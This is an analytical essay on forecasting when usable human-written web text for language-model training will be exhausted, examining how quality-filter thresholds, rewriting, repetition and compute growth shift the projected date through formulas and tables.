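One answer is to count rewritten text as usable. The usable share is meant to measure how much of the web can train a good model, and that includes pages that can do so after rewriting. Pipelines already strip menus and delete bad lines, and the remaining text is still considered human. Rewriting changes the text much more, but the facts still come from a person.

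The other option is to count rewritten text separately, since a forecast of human text should not grow whenever someone writes another prompt. In Nemotron-CC, the top three quality levels hold 70% of the real text. Adding the paraphrases of low-quality pages raises the total to 78% of the real text, and adding the rewrites of high-quality pages raises it to 113%, which is impossible for a usable share. Su and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting real and synthetic tokens separately.

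A forecast is better if it counts rejected pages rescued by rewriting separately from extra versions of accepted pages. A rescued page is a new source, so it can be counted once, at no more than its original length, on a separate line beside the usable share. Another version of an accepted page is closer to another pass over that page, so it belongs with the gain from repetition.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin et al., 2026) treats paraphrases similarly. As Roberts and colleagues describe it, the law discounts both repeated and paraphrased tokens relative to fresh ones, and their value falls as models grow. It projects that paraphrasing will stop helping beyond 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues still saw a benefit at 22 billion, where loss was 0.98 bits per byte with paraphrases and 1.06 with original text alone. However, that model had plenty of fresh text,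 and about a third of the improvement came from code.

How much rewriting adds to the accepted text depends on how strict the filter was. If a filter keeps a tenth of the pages, making 9% of the rejected pages usable adds about 80% to the accepted text. NVIDIA's looser threshold leaves much less text to rewrite, and the 336 billion tokens of paraphrases would add only 11% to the text it accepts.

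## How far the exhaustion date moves with the threshold

The DCLM-Baseline recipe keeps about 2% of raw web text, and Mohri and colleagues argue that a developer with enough compute should keep all of it. Moving the threshold from one extreme to the other would increase the stock of usable text almost fiftyfold, but would delay the exhaustion date by only four or five years because training sets have grown so quickly.

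### A formula for the date

Let D be the size of the largest training set today and S the effective stock, both in tokens. Let g and s be their growth rates in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. After t years the training set has D × 10^(gt) tokens and the stock has S × 10^(st). The two are equal when

t = log₁₀(S / D) / (g − s).

The effective stock is the raw stock times the usable share times the gain from repetition. Because the exhaustion date depends on the logarithm of this product, the usable share adds its own term to the date, log₁₀(usable share) / (g − s). Doubling the usable share therefore delays exhaustion by the same number of years whether the web is large or small.

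The 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues starts with training sets of 10 trillion tokens, which grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude (2.4-fold) a year. Its central inputs give an effective stock of 326 trillion tokens at a usable share of 20%. If the stock does not grow, training sets will use all of it after log₁₀(32.6) / 0.38 = 4.0 years, at the start of 2028.

Doubling the usable share adds log₁₀(2) / 0.38 years, or about nine and a half months, the time a training set takes to double.

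The table shows the formula's results for other shares. The dates are in decimal years, calculated with 10 trillion tokens as the figure for the start of 2024. If that figure is for the middle of the year, every date is half a year later.

| Usable share | Example | Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Years from 2024 | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A filter twice as strict as DCLM-Baseline | 16 | 0.6 | 2024.6 |
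| 2.1% | DCLM-Baseline recipe | 34 | 1.4 | 2025.4 |
| 10% | Bottom of the 2024 range | 163 | 3.2 | 2027.2 |
| 20% | Middle of the 2024 range | 326 | 4.0 | 2028.0 |
| 40% | Top of the 2024 range | 653 | 4.8 | 2028.8 |
| 100% | No filter | 1,632 | 5.8 | 2029.8 |

The 2.1% comes from a sample of Common Crawl, and applying it to the whole indexed web is only an illustration. It also reflects the removal of duplicates and of text in other languages, so the second row shows the effect of more than quality filtering. The gain from repetition is the same in every row, although a developer with a strict filter would probably repeat the text more often than one with no filter.

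### The threshold compared with other uncertainties

The same formula converts the other uncertain inputs into years. Each row below changes one input and leaves the rest alone.

| Input | Range | Ratio of highest to lowest | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stock | 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens | 16 | 3.2 years |
| Usable share | 10% to 40% | 4 | 1.6 years |
| Gain from repetition | 2 to 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 year |
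| Overtraining | None to fivefold | 2.2 | 0.9 years |

Fivefold overtraining means using five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. At the same compute, this takes √5, or 2.2, times as many tokens in total. Villalobos and colleagues also consider hundredfold overtraining, which moves their date to 2025. This is consistent with the formula, in which needing ten times as much text brings the date forward by 2.6 years.

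The forecast may already include some of the effect of overtraining, because the historical data on training set growth includes models such as Llama 3 70B, which Meta overtrained about tenfold. The full adjustment applies only to a projection that starts from compute and assumes the Chinchilla rule.

The share of text kept in practice varies more widely than the 10% to 40% range, under which the threshold appears to be the second-largest uncertainty, half the size of the largest. FineWeb-Edu keeps less than 7% of deduplicated English text, while NVIDIA trains on roughly 55%, and the exhaustion dates for those two shares are 2.4 years apart. Moving from DCLM-Baseline to no filter shifts the date by 4.4 years, more than the whole range for the raw stock does. Quality is therefore a secondary uncertainty only if the forecaster has reason to reject these extremes.

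The table, however, counts every usable token equally. Under the weights that Liu and colleagues fitted to their quality bands, keeping 40% of the text instead of 10% only doubles the value of the stock. That delays exhaustion by about 0.8 years, rather than the 1.6 years that equal counting gives. Keeping all of the text adds less than two months more. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the late dates at the bottom of the first table depend on a lot of text that a model would learn little from.

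Villalobos and colleagues estimated that using text from closed social media platforms and private messages as well would bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. Moving the threshold from the bottom of their range to the top has about the same effect, without the legal and privacy problems.

### Where the formula is too simple

The published forecast is a simulation with random inputs. Its median is also 2028, but its other results differ from the formula's.

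If the stock of text grows by 5% a year, the formula's central date moves from 2028.0 to 2028.2. At 10%, the simulation's maximum, it moves to 2028.5. The date is even less sensitive to whether people or AI write the new pages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research by the firm Graphite suggesting that AI has generated over half of newly published online content since January 2025. If that cut the growth of human text from 5% a year to 2.5%, exhaustion would come about six weeks sooner.

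Assuming a constant growth rate is a more serious simplification. The simulation's two projections of demand diverge after about 2030, which probably explains why its 80% interval, 2026 to 2032, extends two years before the median but four years after it. If training sets grow more slowly in the 2030s, a larger stock delays exhaustion by more than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore more reliable for strict thresholds, which give early dates, than for loose ones.

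### Why the 2022 dates were so far apart

In the earlier forecast, the effect of the quality threshold on the exhaustion date depended on how fast demand grew. The forecast's central estimates were 9 trillion words of high-quality text and 741 trillion words of all text, about 82 times as much. The two stocks would run out 7.9 years apart on the historical projection and 16.4 years apart on the slower compute projection.

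A ratio of 82 is 1.92 orders of magnitude. Villalobos and colleagues found that language datasets were doubling every 15.8 months, or growing by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, 82-fold growth takes 8.4 years, close to the published gap. For the compute projection, the gap of 16.4 years implies average growth relative to the stock of only 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.3-fold.

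The compute projection reached the high-quality stock slightly before the historical projection did, so it must have slowed later, as training sets grew from the size of that stock to the size of the larger one. Which text counted as good mattered a great deal to anyone using these forecasts, because it determined whether the shortage would arrive almost immediately or perhaps around 2040.

If training sets grew 1.3-fold a year, the exhaustion dates for the range from 10% to 40% would span more than five years. At the 2.4-fold growth in the 2024 forecast, they span 1.6 years. The threshold therefore mattered less in the 2024 forecast than in the earlier one, partly because developers were increasing their training sets faster. It would matter more again if that growth slowed.

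### Newer growth rates

Two more recent estimates of annual growth are higher than 2.4-fold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) reports that the training sets of frontier language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's page about dataset sizes gives 3.7-fold a year for language modelling, and its list of models goes back to 2010.

The list also provides a newer starting point, Alibaba's Qwen3, which was released in late April 2025 and used 36 trillion tokens. The 2024 forecast's trend implied about 32 trillion for that date. A year earlier, the largest set on the list was Llama 3's, at 15 trillion tokens, so the largest disclosed sets grew about 2.4-fold in a year. This growth is closer to the old rate than to either of the new ones.

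The list gives one far larger figure, 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but only 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day. The larger figure seems to be inferred from the model's estimated compute, not a count of distinct text, so the calculation below starts from Qwen3.

The table applies the same formula with 36 trillion tokens in late April 2025 and the same effective stocks as before. The column for 1.5-fold growth shows a hypothetical case in which developers have slowed down.

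| Usable share | 1.5-fold growth | 2.7-fold growth | 3.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | already passed | already passed | already passed |
| 2.1% | already passed | already passed | already passed |
| 10% | 2029.1 | 2026.9 | 2026.5 |
| 20% | 2030.8 | 2027.5 | 2027.0 |
| 40% | 2032.5 | 2028.2 | 2027.5 |
| 100% | 2034.7 | 2029.2 | 2028.2 |

Epoch AI wrote that public text could plausibly run out before 2027. With 2.7-fold growth and no overtraining, the formula gives a date that early only if the usable share is about 12% or less. With fivefold overtraining, that limit rises to about 26%. The prediction is compatible with the 2024 range, but it requires either a fairly strict threshold or a developer who favours small models.

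According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the dataset sizes of several of their most resource-intensive models, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the prediction has come true. The developers who do publish figures have not kept up with the trend of 2.7-fold growth a year. Starting from Qwen3, that growth would have produced a training set of about 175 trillion tokens by December 2026, but NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in 2026, used 20 trillion.

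A slowdown is plausible because Epoch AI expected compute to shift towards training models to reason, which needs much less human text. It cited an estimate that one such model, DeepSeek R1, used only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, from which it generated trillions of tokens of its own. If the amount of human text used in training has grown only 1.5-fold a year since Qwen3, going from 10% to 40% moves the exhaustion date from early 2029 to mid-2032. That shift of three and a half years is about twice as large as the one in the 2024 forecast.

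Stanford HAI also reports that leading AI researchers have publicly claimed that the pool of high-quality human text is already exhausted, often called "peak data". If the largest training sets were about the size of Qwen3's, the exhausted stock would be 36 trillion tokens. By the formula, that corresponds to a usable share of 2.2%, almost exactly what the DCLM-Baseline recipe keeps. The researchers may have had larger, undisclosed training sets in mind, or text that their companies could legally obtain. But people who agree about what the web contains can still disagree about whether text has run out if some count only the best 2% as usable and others count the best 20%.

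### A threshold that loosens as compute grows

Each calculation so far holds the threshold still while training sets grow. The experiments on repetition and on unfiltered text suggest that it should move, because larger models with more compute can make use of text that smaller ones should skip. The usable share then has a growth rate of its own, u, and the formula becomes

t = log₁₀(S / D) / (g − s − u),

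until the share reaches 100% and can grow no further.

If the usable share is 20% in 2024 and doubles every four years (u = 0.075), exhaustion under the 2024 inputs moves from the start of 2028 to the start of 2029. By then, developers are using 47% of the web. Loosening the threshold further could not delay exhaustion past 2029.8, the date with no filter.

Compute now drives both supply and demand in the formula, so the two are no longer independent. Faster growth in compute brings exhaustion closer when the threshold is fixed, but when the threshold can move, it also makes more text usable, which partly offsets the effect. The 2024 simulation draws supply and demand independently at random, so it includes some unlikely combinations, such as enormous training runs with very strict filters.

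The Chinchilla rule gives the amount of text needed at each level of compute. In the 2024 forecast, the effective stock in 2028 is about 400 trillion tokens. If that stock comes from a usable 20% of the indexed web, the whole indexed web would supply about 2,000 trillion tokens, including the gain from repetition. The last column is the text needed divided by that total.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Text needed (trillion tokens) | Share of the indexed web needed |
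|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 | 2% |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 | 6% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 | 20% |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 816 | 41% |
| 10³⁰ | 1,826 | 91% |
| 5 × 10³⁰ | 4,082 | 204% |

The first row is roughly the size of the largest training runs that Mohri and colleagues found estimates for. At that size, a developer can filter as strictly as DCLM-Baseline does without running out of text. The third row is the run that exhausts the stock in the 2024 forecast. The fifth is the level at which Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text will overtake the RefinedWeb recipe.

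The compute levels in the third and fifth rows, 5 × 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP, differ by a factor of 20. Compute would take just under two years to grow that much at the fivefold yearly rate given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Both levels may arrive later than the 2024 forecast assumed. Epoch AI's forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 would put 5 × 10²⁸ around the middle of 2029 and 10³⁰ in 2031.

Over those two years, the need for text would grow by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. If developers steadily loosened the threshold over the same period, from admitting 20% of text to admitting 100%, supply would grow by a factor of 5 and keep pace. Each run would use all the text that met the threshold at the time, and loosening the threshold would provide more for the next run until no text was left to add.

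That match is unreliable because the projection of 10³⁰ FLOP is for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, less than half of the estimated 510 trillion on the indexed web. The compute needed grows slightly faster than the square of the amount of text, so the crossing point for the larger pool is about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. As compute grew from 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to that point, the need for text would grow tenfold. Dropping the filter would multiply the supply only by five, so the threshold would loosen too slowly to prevent a shortage.

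### What a developer would do in between

On this projection, dropping the filter at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be a mistake, because raw text would outperform filtered text only with 20 to 100 times as much compute. But a developer who kept the old threshold would soon have to repeat tokens. A usable share of 20% gives about 125 trillion unique tokens in 2028. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP under the Chinchilla rule would make about 15 passes through them, and Chai and Xiong found that the average repeated token had lost half its value after four to ten passes.

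The developer could instead train a larger model on the same amount of text, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They modelled this with a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens. Adding parameters gave the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but it took two to three orders of magnitude more compute. They expected progress to continue this way for three to six years, slowing until it reached a plateau.

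Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who responds to a shortage of text by undertraining a larger model also makes the rejected pages more useful. The plateau in the 2024 model comes partly from holding the stock at 300 trillion tokens, although a developer with models that large would have good reason to loosen the threshold and add to it.

The developer should probably loosen the filter in stages, starting with the pages nearest the threshold. At 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the developer might admit text down to the 40% mark, which would let in the canal diary and many pages in languages that an English filter had rejected. The filter could keep out garbled text and the hose listing for much longer, since they add little that a model can use. At each stage, the developer would compare using the next unit of compute for another pass over the best text, a first pass over somewhat worse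 text, or more parameters.

With a threshold set this way, no single year marks when text runs out. The 2024 forecast's date is when developers who want the most from each training run have to start accepting pages they used to reject. The date when they have used every page worth using comes later, and it depends on how useful the lowest-quality pages are to models far larger than any researchers have tested.
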